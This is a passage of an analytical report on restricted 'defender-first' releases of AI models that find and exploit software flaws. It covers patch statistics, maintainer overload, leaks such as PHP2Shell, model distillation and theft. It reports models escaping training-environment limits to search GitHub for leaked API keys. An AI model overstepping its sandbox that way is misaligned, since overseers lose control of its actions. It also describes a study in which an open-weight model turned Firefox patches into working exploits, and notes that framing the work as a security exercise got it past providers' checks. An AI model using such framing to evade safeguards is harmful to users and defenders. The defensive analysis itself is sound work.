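Anthropic also keeps a public ledger that lists each finding separately. Each entry begins as a hash, a string of characters computed from the report, which lets outsiders check later that nobody has altered the report. Anthropic adds the project's name and the type of flaw only when the disclosure window closes.

VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has tracked this ledger since it appeared. In September, its researcher Garrity counted 202 fixed vulnerabilities out of 26,153 findings (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). In November, he counted 217 out of 37,966, or 0.6%, and called this "a staggering failure" (VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

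Anthropic's dashboard, which gives only totals, has always shown more fixes than the ledger:

| | Late May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Fixed, according to the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |

Between September and November, the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard gained 208. Most of the mismatch is more likely due to delay than to Anthropic using AI to compile the ledger without checking it properly, which is what Garrity suspected after noticing the mismatch in September. Anthropic normally keeps a flaw's details private for about 45 days after the patch to give users time to install it. It also updates the ledger in occasional large batches. VulnCheck itself noted in June that the number of fixes had not changed for nearly three weeks.

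Garrity's other research also suggests that 217 is too low. He has traced 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) to Anthropic's work. Maintainers usually publish a CVE when they have a fix, so the true number of fixes is probably closer to the dashboard's figure than to the ledger's.

VulnCheck has a commercial reason to present its own data as better than Anthropic's, but anyone can repeat its count of the ledger. VulnCheck wrongly treated the ledger as complete. The 629 is harder to check, because Anthropic compiled it and the details of many entries are still private.

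The percentage patched also depends on the denominator. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 of the 37,966 findings to maintainers, who had patched 629 of them, or 12%, up from 6% in May. That is the better measure of how maintainers are coping, because they can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. For the whole process from discovery to patch, the share of all findings patched is more relevant. It was 1.7%, although many of the findings are minor and some are wrong.

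Garrity is still right that repair is falling behind. By May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities, about 1,500 of which had no patch. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 3,500 more and maintainers patched 532, which left almost 4,500 unpatched.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered VulnCheck directly. Infosecurity Magazine asked Anthropic for comment but had not received any by 11 November, when it reported Garrity's findings in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The closest thing to a reply is *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026), which explains that the total number of reports fell in November because Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates of its own findings.

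In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), published in June, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier had made the broader complaint that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected the public to take its word for the rest. The hashes partly address this complaint because they will eventually let outsiders check what Anthropic had found, but they are not evidence that anyone fixed the flaws.

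The ledger and the dashboard also leave out the code that Glasswing's partners own. By May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software, compared with 6,202 in the open-source scan. The ledger and the dashboard therefore can't show whether Glasswing as a whole succeeded.

### What curl rejected

OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched in October, sends its findings straight to maintainers without human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company had been able to review only about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities.

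The maintainers of curl, a tool and code library for transferring data that runs in an estimated 30 billion installations, signed up at the end of October. On 5 November they received 45 vulnerability reports in a single email. The scanner had rated one as medium and the other 44 as low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
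| Ordinary bug with no security risk | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong one had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

VulnCheck questioned Anthropic's rate of true positives, citing an interim tally in which curl had rejected 19 of 34 reports. The final tally supports a narrower criticism, because the scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases but wrongly called 36 of those problems vulnerabilities. Stenberg, who leads curl, thought the reports were high in quality but used the word "vulnerability" far too readily. He added that curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

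These results are a poor guide to the scanner's more serious findings. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that professional testers checked 97 high and critical findings from an early version. By Anthropic's account, 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. However, Claude overrates severity. Among the flaws for which the ledger gave both ratings in September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way.

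Minor reports still take time to handle. Two weeks after the email, curl had not yet dealt with 11 of the bugs. Stenberg wrote that if the findings stayed this trivial, the project might reconsider taking part.

### Where repair kept up

In its Firefox 150 browser release, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. It rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the company shipped 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides the 271, it fixed 41 flaws that outsiders had reported and 111 that it had found itself, about a third of the 111 with Mythos Preview.

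After fixing a first batch of flaws that Anthropic sent in February, Mozilla built its own search system on top of its existing fuzzing tools. The system runs many copies of a model in parallel and tells each one to look for a bug in a particular file. Each copy must produce a test case that reproduces any bug it reports, which filters out most speculative reports. Mozilla then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining bugs and passes them to engineers. Mozilla developed this process with Claude Opus 4.6, so it only had to swap models when Mythos Preview arrived. People still had to write and review the patches, and more than 100 contributed code.

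Mozilla and curl count vulnerabilities differently, which exaggerates the contrast between them. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity if it causes certain kinds of memory error, and assumes a determined attacker could exploit it. Its engineers don't usually test this by building an exploit, and an attacker generally needs several such bugs to take over the browser. curl's maintainers ask whether a flaw could plausibly hurt anyone in real use. Under curl's standard, some of Mozilla's 271 vulnerabilities might have counted as ordinary bugs.

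There is less evidence from other companies. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic's May report doesn't give the number Cloudflare fixed. According to the report, a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. This fits Mosk's finding that firms with early access published more vulnerabilities without taking longer to fix them.

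Companies without access to Mythos Preview also patched vulnerabilities. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, used the weaker Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 in their own code. That is about 700 a week, compared with an average of about 23 a week for open-source maintainers between May and November. Anthropic did not publish the severity of the 2,100, or how many other flaws the product had found, so the two rates are only roughly comparable.

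| Code | Who repairs it | How a fix reaches users | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Mozilla, with outside contributors | Mozilla updates the browser | 271 fixes in one release |
| Cloudflare's systems | Cloudflare's staff | Cloudflare updates its own servers | 2,000 bugs found |
| Claude Security customers' code | The customers' developers | Mostly the customers' own updates | Over 2,100 patches in three weeks |
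| Projects in Anthropic's open-source scan | Maintainers, many of them volunteers | Distributors, manufacturers and administrators pass it on | 629 patches by November |

The companies own the code, so they can assign paid staff to fix a flaw, test the fix on their own systems, and release it when they choose. An open-source maintainer may be a volunteer who hears about the flaw from a stranger and has to fit the work around a job.

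Firefox is open source too, so publishing the code doesn't explain slow repairs. Mozilla has paid engineers and can update its users directly. curl has neither to the same degree. Its library is built into cars, printers and medical devices, and a fix reaches these products only when their manufacturers issue updates, as with wolfSSL.

### The load on maintainers

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Much of the burden now comes from accurate reports rather than false ones. In January, Stenberg ended curl's rewards for bug reports because of a flood of low-quality AI reports. Since the spring he has seen hardly any of those, but curl now gets so many accurate reports that he describes the new problem as much harder.

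Other projects have had similar trouble. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now receives roughly 70. In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the project's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", partly because different people kept reporting the same flaws.

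Some maintainers stopped for a while. curl called its break the Summer of Bliss. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, followed its example and paused security work from 17 September to 6 October. It watched for emergencies, but none came. The foundation issues CVEs for many of its projects, and *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) reports that it had published 146 by late October, compared with three in all of 2025. September was its busiest month so far, even with the pause. Unpaid volunteers do most of this work in JavaScript, and Gascón expects another break around the end of the year.

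A three-week pause uses up about 15% of a roughly 20-week head start. But a developer planning a release should expect such pauses, because volunteers may quit without them.

curl has also changed its rules. Stenberg's blog archive, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, sets out a policy that took effect on 26 October. People who find low or medium flaws must now report them in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them, while high and critical ones stay private. Stenberg accepts that attackers will see the minor flaws slightly earlier. He thought the project had no choice, because its main maintainers were close to their limit.

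### Attempts to relieve it

OSS Scanner removes the wait for Anthropic's reviewers but leaves maintainers to review the findings themselves. To limit that work, a project can pause the reports, leave the service, or tell the scanner what to ignore. It can also take as long as it needs over unreviewed findings, which carry no 90-day deadline. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only for projects that already keep up with verified severe reports. The service therefore helps better-staffed projects find more flaws but does little for those that are already overwhelmed.

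GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its owner Microsoft tried the opposite approach. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which the companies reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. This takes more work for whoever runs the scan, but maintainers receive an average of only 16 or 17 reports per project.

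Companies and foundations also announced at least five joint efforts between May and July. IBM and Red Hat started Lightwell, the Linux Foundation started Akrites, and the security company Chainguard started Athena. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, which is meant to become a clearinghouse for reporting vulnerabilities and coordinating their repair.

Chainguard's security chief told Poireault that banks had used advanced models to find vulnerabilities that they weren't equipped to fix. A bank can ask Chainguard or Red Hat for a repaired version of a library. That protects the bank, but everyone else benefits only if the repair also goes into the original project. Lightwell's stated mission is to meet the needs of Red Hat's business customers, so it will probably help hospitals and small firms less unless it shares its repairs.

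The Atlantic Council, a think tank, wants AI companies to go further and give lasting support to open-source projects rather than using them as test beds for their models. Given the numbers above, paying people to review and write patches would probably protect more users than paying for more scanning.

### What a programme should publish

The most useful measure is the share of severe vulnerabilities that users are protected from when the head start ends:

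protected share = (sum, over all patched severe flaws, of the fraction of systems with the patch installed) ÷ (number of severe flaws confirmed)

Suppose reviewers confirm 100 severe flaws and maintainers patch 40 of them. If half of the affected systems have installed each patch by the day attackers get the same capability, the protected share is 40 × 0.5 ÷ 100, or 20%. A developer that counted only the patches would report 40%.

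Public data are not enough to calculate this share for Glasswing, but they give a rough upper limit for the open-source scan. Attackers could download GLM-5.3, which writes exploits well, from about the end of August. At that point the dashboard showed about 421 patches, while Anthropic expected its findings up to May to include nearly 3,900 severe flaws. Even if all 421 patches were for severe flaws and every user had installed them, they would have fixed only about 11% of that total. The figure was about 16% by early November, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out that month. These percentages leave out silent fixes, which would raise them, and severe flaws found since May, which would lower them.

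Installation of fixes is the hardest part to measure. A browser maker can see which versions its users run, and a cloud company knows the state of its own servers. For a library inside routers and cars, a developer may have to estimate installations from download figures and surveys of devices on the internet, and should publish the estimate as a range.

A developer should also publish:

- **Results by month of discovery.** Running totals mix flaws found yesterday with flaws found in April. Following each month's findings separately would show whether repair is speeding up.
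- **Confirmed severe flaws that nobody has reported,** with the age of the oldest. In May Anthropic disclosed that it had 827. An attacker who finds one of these faces a maintainer who has had no warning.
- **Maintainers' verdicts.** These should include their severity ratings and the reports they rejected, because the model and the reviewers can both misjudge how a project is used.
- **Fixes by partners.** Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs matter to its customers only once it has repaired them.
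- **Repairs that the programme did not cause.** Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.
- **Requests to slow down.** A rising number would warn the developer that more scanning will only lengthen the queue.

The developer should decide in advance when to publish these totals, and one of the dates should fall soon after attackers get an equivalent model. If the developer waited for every disclosure window to close, the totals would come too late for anyone deciding on the next release. Publishing the totals earlier would not help attackers find a particular flaw.

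## Finding the ways a restricted release helps attackers sooner

An attacker can learn where to look from a published fix, but not from totals. A defender-first release could also help attackers if news of a flaw gets out before the fix, if the announcement encourages rivals to train similar models, or if someone steals, misuses or copies the restricted model.

### Fixes that point to the flaw

Mozilla puts security fixes into Firefox's public source code before it ships the version that contains them, so anyone can read a fix before users can install it. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that Mozilla labels the fixes as ordinary improvements and gives no details of the flaws. Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI tested what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3 before the fixed version ships.

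They gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and all the information public on the day that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users and let it work alone for up to 48 hours. The model had to recognise which code changes were security fixes and decide which flaws to use. It succeeded if it built a web page that stole a file from the computer of anyone who opened the page. In a real attack, that file could contain saved passwords.

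GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Its fastest success took about 12 hours, and computing cost about $1,000 per version. An attacker could therefore have had a working attack on every release over those 40 days for about $6,000. Each version was current for just under a week on average, so an attacker who started on release day and needed the full 48 hours would still have had more than four days to use the attack.

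The date limit on information kept the model from learning anything that became public later. The researchers also worked in an offline copy of the environment, so they put no real users at risk. Neither Z.ai nor any of the companies hosting the model blocked the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but a criminal could describe an attack the same way.

They tried the same approach on Google's Chrome browser and got no comparable attack after spending about $100,000. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

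The $1,000 figure leaves out preparation. The Firefox research cost over $100,000 in total, including the offline environment and early trials, and an attacker starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that. The published fixes alone were also not enough to attack the most recent versions. For those, the model needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Cornelißen says it rediscovered in every attempt. The study therefore measured GLM-5.3's skill at finding zero-days as well as at reading patches. Mozilla fixed the second flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, which should make later attacks harder.

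Stronger models can turn patches into exploits without seeing the source code. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches and 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code Microsoft keeps private. The model built eight working exploits from each set. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) adds that the first demonstration for Windows took 31 minutes and the slowest full exploit about 5.7 hours. Rescorla had hoped that vendors of closed-source software could fix a flaw without revealing it. That looks unlikely if an attacker has a model like Mythos Preview, though Ament and colleagues have not tested whether open-weight models can do the same.

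Attackers were studying fixes long before Glasswing, and some exploit flaws quickly. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Marimo, a programming tool, less than ten hours after its disclosure. The release mainly increases the number of fixes to study, as happened with the jump in Mozilla's fixes in April. Gascón reports that the public catalogue, which covers all software, gained 86,430 vulnerabilities by 25 October, 123% more than by the same date a year earlier. That count includes flaws of every severity and from every source, so only part of the rise can be due to restricted models.

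How much a fix helps attackers also depends on when it comes out. In May, attackers who read a Firefox fix had no open-weight model as good as GLM-5.3. By October, they could use one to turn such a fix into an attack for about $1,000. Maintainers still have to patch thousands of the flaws Anthropic reported, and attackers will have the better model for every fix published from now on. Repairing a flaw early in a head start is therefore worth more than repairing it late.

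### Whether secrecy still works in open source

An embargo is an agreement among the people who know about a flaw to keep it secret until a fix is ready. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents have made embargoes less effective in open-source projects because the agents can turn public clues into working exploits. Clues are hard to avoid when a project works in public, since a proposed change or a new test can reveal the flaw. Cornelißen mentions a maintainer of the programming language OCaml whose security fix attracted a scan ten minutes after it appeared.

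The argument is strongest for projects that discuss and test their fixes in public, and weaker for those that prepare fixes privately, since an AI agent then has nothing to read until the fix comes out. But working privately doesn't stop someone else from finding the same flaw, as security researcher Himanshu Anand points out in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

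Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and delivering them to users faster. They also advise against publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, but that may be too slow when an exploit takes less than two days. A reader comment under Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) lists private development, continuous shipping and virtual patching (blocking an attack before it reaches the vulnerable software) among Madhavapeddy's proposals.

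When a fix is developed privately, fewer outsiders can check it for mistakes. Virtual patching works for a website behind a protective service but not for most household devices. Epoch AI's researchers are most worried about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months. For such products, a developer running a defender-first release should involve the manufacturers before the maintainer publishes anything, so that the device updates come out with the fix.

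### When news gets out before the fix

PHP, a programming language, runs some 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers were preparing fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that were more than a decade old and could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, had found one of them in 2024 but stalled for months on fixing it, according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026). Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that researchers at the time thought nobody could exploit the flaws.

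AI changed that judgement. The security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify a critical flaw as part of an OpenAI programme for auditing open-source software, and built working exploits. Another security firm, Wiz, found both flaws independently. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes the two months of preparation that followed. PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes, while Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections for use before the announcement.

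Then the details leaked. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) blames the leak and the broken embargo for turning a routine patch into an emergency. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, collected the reports as they came in:

| October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17th | Someone tries the exploit on a decoy server run by Amazon |
| 21st, about 02:00 UTC | Amazon sees the first of several demonstration exploits |
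| 21st, 14:00 UTC | PHP's maintainers release the patches |
| 24th | An attack succeeds against a researcher's decoy server |
| 25th | The security company Dream finds traces of a campaign that took over 25 servers |

Amazon could not tell how the person behind the first attempt had learned of the flaws. That person may have heard about them through a leak or found them independently.

Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites on the day of the patches. Government agencies also took services offline. Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) points out that these shutdowns were precautions and don't show that anyone had hacked the sites. Urgent fixes for GitLab and Node.js came out the same week, and many of the same administrators had to install those too.

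By 26 October nobody had reported mass exploitation. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, described "mass activity" soon after the patches, but this meant attempts rather than break-ins, and Wiz saw only a limited number of cases. Some attacks did cause damage. Dream identified servers in a US government-affiliated network, among others, and thought the campaign was Chinese and AI-assisted. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, counts 24 firewalls in total, with targets in four countries.

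Fast patching only partly explains why the damage stayed small. Hunt (2026) notes in *Weekly Update 527* that a huge number of neglected websites survived without ever getting the patch. One explanation, quoted by Tsai, is that the exploit worked well on test machines but much less reliably on busy real servers. If so, defenders were partly lucky, and a leak about a more reliable exploit could do far more harm.

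A restricted release did not cause this episode, since ordinary customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol by August, though with its safeguards on. The flaws would probably have come out eventually, because the PHP Foundation had known of one for two years and a second firm found both. By Rescorla's inequality, this high chance of rediscovery means that reporting the flaws was probably right despite the leak.

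The case still matters for defender-first releases, because their partners share findings in the same way. Every extra organisation that knows about a flaw, and every extra week of waiting, makes a leak more likely, just as giving the model to more recipients makes it more likely that the model leaks. Yet Cloudflare could not have prepared protections without being told about the flaw. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, OpenAI has since published a five-stage plan, based on the PHP experience, in which maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first.

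That plan would work better alongside a shorter secret period. Maintainers could finish and test the patch before telling a wide group, so they could release it within hours if the news got out. In this case, four days passed between the first known attempt and the patches. Volunteers can't release a patch within hours without help, which is one reason the PHP Foundation wants companies that depend on the language to pay for its security.

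### Showing rivals what is possible

An announcement can help attackers even if it reveals no flaw. Before April 2026, a company that wanted to train a model to write exploits could not be sure the effort would succeed. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview removed much of that doubt.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publication reduces misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, and whether they can understand and apply it. They also ask how many more people will look for a solution once they know of the problem, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders because a patch usually solves the problem and anyone can copy the patch. They warn that the same can't be assumed for AI research, since some harmful uses of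 AI have no equivalent of a patch.

Their questions give different answers for the three things a developer might publish:

- **The announcement** tells rivals that the skill is within reach, but it also warns defenders, who can't prepare for something they haven't heard of. The joint repair efforts of May to July followed soon after Anthropic's.
- **The methods** help both sides. Defenders can copy the simple set-up that Carlini and colleagues described for finding flaws, while a rival learns from the same paper that ordinary coding progress may be enough.
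- **A benchmark with automatic scoring** can double as training material. A developer can let its model attempt similar tasks thousands of times and reward each success. Defenders gain less directly, although public tests help them to estimate when attackers will catch up.

Z.ai is the best candidate for a rival that followed Anthropic's example. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21% on ExploitBench, and two months later Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The two testers may have used different set-ups, so the true improvement is uncertain. But the base model had not changed, so the gain came from further training.

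Accounts differ on whether Z.ai intended to train hacking skill. According to noze, Z.ai titled its announcement "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", and "emergent" suggests the skill was a by-product. Axios described the training as deliberate and said Chinese developers more generally were fine-tuning their open-weight models for cyber tasks. Both accounts could be partly right if Z.ai trained the model to find flaws and it learned to exploit them as a result.

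Neither account shows that Anthropic's announcement was the reason. Z.ai sells coding models, and models that get better at coding tend to get better at hacking too. Fasano and colleagues attribute the spread to the general pace of progress in AI. They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in that explanation, but it fits what is known about how Mythos Preview became good at hacking.

If the announcement had led many developers to work on hacking capability, open-weight models should have caught up faster in hacking than in other skills. The measurements don't clearly show this. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell between 2025 and July 2026, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose slightly, which is the pattern an announcement effect would produce. But in October, Barry estimated that the hacking lag was back to six to seven months. In September, Epoch AI had found open-weight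 models about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, a skill that no developer restricts. One test of visual skill is a poor control, but it gives no sign that open-weight models were catching up unusually fast in hacking.

Better evidence would come from dated records inside rival companies. The announcement probably influenced a company that bought or built hacking exercises for its models only after 7 April, but it didn't start the work if the company had ordered them in February. Former employees, job advertisements and suppliers' sales records could help to fix the date. Outsiders could also compare gains on public benchmarks with gains on private tests, because a rival that trained on material like the public benchmarks should improve more on them.

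### How much acceleration the fixes can offset

If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview secret and unused, other developers would still have made the hacking skill public, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also beat AISI's projection that spring. Anthropic's announcement may therefore have sped rivals up by weeks, but probably not by a year.

Even a few weeks matter, and the release has to make up for them through repairs. Here is an invented example covering one year. Without the announcement, attackers get the capability in week 24 and use it for the remaining 28 weeks. With it, they get the capability d weeks earlier. If every flaw does the same damage in each week of attack, and nobody fixes any more flaws after attackers catch up, the release breaks even when defenders have by then removed this share of the flaws from users' systems:

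share needed = d ÷ (28 + d)

| Attackers get the capability earlier by | Share of flaws that defenders must have removed |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 3% |
| 4 weeks | 13% |
| 8 weeks | 22% |
| 12 weeks | 30% |

In Anthropic's open-source scan, maintainers had patched at most about 11% of the expected severe flaws when GLM-5.3's weights came out. On these assumptions, those patches would offset an acceleration of about three and a half weeks, and less once slow installation is counted. Partners' fixes to their own code would raise the figure, perhaps by a lot. A developer that expects its announcement to speed up rivals by months therefore needs flaws to be patched much faster than they have been in the open-source scan.

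The developer can also reduce the acceleration by announcing the danger and the results while withholding detailed methods and automatically scored tests until an equivalent open-weight model exists. Government testers such as AISI and CAISI could use the tests in the meantime. Withholding them would also hurt defenders, since small teams learn from published methods and outside researchers can't check a result without the test. Keeping the model's existence secret would be worse, because defenders would have no reason to hurry.

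### Theft, borrowed accounts and copying

Attackers would get the full capability at once if someone stole the model's weights and passed them on. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of this as of December 2025. However, Trent (2026) reports in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* that three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's private code repository in late July 2026. They started from OpenAI's community forum, which used an outdated software component, and then used a mistake in OpenAI's sign-in system. Claude helped write the exploit.

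This case shows how a gap in patching can endanger a developer. A fix for the forum's component already existed, but nobody had treated it as a security fix, so OpenAI was running a version without it. The repository involved held code rather than model weights, so this was not model theft.

A restricted release adds little to the risk that the model's weights are stolen, though the publicity may attract more thieves. The developer can keep few copies of the weights, separate them from systems that ordinary staff log in to, and limit how much data can leave the network. The weights of a large model are a very big file, so a strict limit makes theft slow and easier to notice. *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that some models got past the limits of their test or training environments in 2026, so the same barriers also have to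 hold against the model itself.

The release does create a risk that someone will misuse a partner's account. The misuse can continue until the developer notices, which may take many sessions, as it did with the Ethiopian attacker. Usually only the developer and the partner would know about it, so a lack of public cases is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. A developer could help by publishing how many accounts it has suspended and how long the misuse lasted.

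Hardware security keys and company-controlled devices make stolen passwords less useful, and the programmes already require some of these. Developers could also define normal use for each partner. If an electricity company's account suddenly starts searching for flaws in browsers, the developer should pause the account and call the company.

A rival could also collect many examples of how a restricted model solves problems and train its own weaker model to imitate them, which is known as distillation. This requires far more use of the restricted model than a single attack does. OpenAI's *Security* lists a 30 September announcement about disrupting "a coordinated model-distillation campaign", though this doesn't show that the campaign was after hacking skill or involved a restricted model.

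Restricting a model's release makes distillation harder, because a rival needs a vetted account to collect its outputs. But the rival can still distill the same company's public models, and training its own model to code better may also make that model better at hacking. The company can make distillation harder by limiting the volume of requests and looking for groups of accounts that send similar ones. It can also supply a finished patch without the reasoning that produced it, as Anthropic's scanning products can do for customers who don't need direct access.

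### Which routes change the date and which change the harm

| Route | Effect on when attackers get the capability | Effect on harm | Would any large repair effort open it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers learn from published fixes | None | More attacks on people who haven't installed the fix | Yes |
| News of a flaw leaks before the fix | None | More attacks before anyone can patch | Yes |
| The announcement encourages rivals | Probably earlier, by an unknown amount | More weeks of attack | Only if it reveals what the model can do |
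| Someone steals the weights | Possibly much earlier | Most flaws may still be open | No, the risk comes from having the model |
| Someone misuses a partner's account | None that lasts, if the developer cuts off access | Attacks until someone notices | No, the risk comes from giving access |
| A rival trains on the model's outputs | Possibly earlier | More weeks of attack | No, the risk comes from giving access |

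The two routes with the best evidence, published fixes and leaked news, affect how much harm attackers do without changing when they get the capability. A thousand human researchers with enough time could have produced just as many fixes and the same leaks. A developer that kept its model in-house and sent maintainers only the findings would also open both routes, so neither is a reason to prefer that option to a defender-first release.

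Account misuse and distillation are better reasons than theft to keep a model inside the company, because both require someone outside to have access. They are also reasons to prefer a restricted release to a general one, which would let far more people try. The risk of theft hardly depends on which option the developer chooses, and rivals will learn what is possible from almost any release the developer announces. The argument that a restricted release speeds the spread of hacking capability is therefore strongest when the alternative is to tell nobody about the model, but that alternative also gives defenders the least time to prepare.

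## Testing whether defence first is a reason or an excuse for release

Developers defend restricted releases mainly by predicting that attackers will soon have similar models anyway. Critics suspect this is an excuse, because the prediction suits companies that want to train and sell such models. The argument may still be sound, and it is easier to judge one premise at a time.

### The argument in four premises

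OpenAI calls the period before attackers catch up the "defender's window". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October 2026, describes it as a brief period when AI can give defenders "a meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". The reasoning, which Anthropic largely shares, runs as follows:

1. Other developers will soon have the same capability, and some may release it without safeguards.
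2. Defenders who get the model now can use the interval to fix flaws.
3. Giving it to selected defenders does not shorten the interval, or not by enough to cancel the benefit.
4. General release, withholding the model and keeping it in-house would all leave people worse protected.

So a developer that has such a model should give it to defenders first.

The companies often state the premise as a claim about other developers. In an April action plan, OpenAI wrote that the capability was unlikely to stay with a few American labs for long. In August its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that open-weight models were only a few months behind. GLM-5.3 soon confirmed this. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most assessments expect China to have comparable models in just under a year, if it doesn't already.

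The claim that defenders can use the interval is only partly true. Mozilla used it well, but maintainers had patched at most about 11% of the expected severe flaws in Anthropic's open-source scan when GLM-5.3's weights came out. The companies say less about whether their own releases shorten the interval. Given the evidence on leaks and rivals, it is plausible that a restricted release shortens it only a little compared with a general one.

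The claim that every alternative is worse is weakest when the alternative is keeping the model in-house. Without outside users, OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could have combined, and over 400 in a popular operating system's kernel. But a developer can't do all of a defender's daily work. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped one bank in Glasswing stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker had taken over a customer's email account.

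### Why the argument stops short of the next model

All four premises assume the model already exists. Once it does, thieves may steal it and rivals may soon build their own, so using it for defence makes sense. But a company deciding whether to train a stronger model can still affect when that model exists. To justify training it, the company would also have to show that rivals would build one about as soon even if it held off, and that defenders need the new model more than they need time to fix the flaws the old one found.

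How rivals respond to a delay matters a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer could finish a new model in month 0 and attackers would have an equivalent in month 5. The developer waits three months.

| How much of the delay passes on to rivals | Attackers get the capability | Defenders' head start |
|---|---|---|
| None, because rivals work to their own schedule | Month 5 | 2 months |
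| Half | Month 6.5 | 3.5 months |
| All, because rivals follow the leader | Month 8 | 5 months |

If rivals work to their own schedule, waiting only hurts defenders, but if rivals follow the leader's schedule, defenders keep their full head start and get three more months to install fixes for flaws they already know about.

The evidence is mixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 arrived in the same spring as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's nearest rival was plainly not waiting for it. Open-weight developers may be different. They have stayed roughly four to seven months behind even as the closed models jumped ahead. That could be because they were learning from the leaders' methods and outputs, or because everyone was improving at a similar pace. A company that cites its rivals as a reason to train should say which explanation it believes and why.

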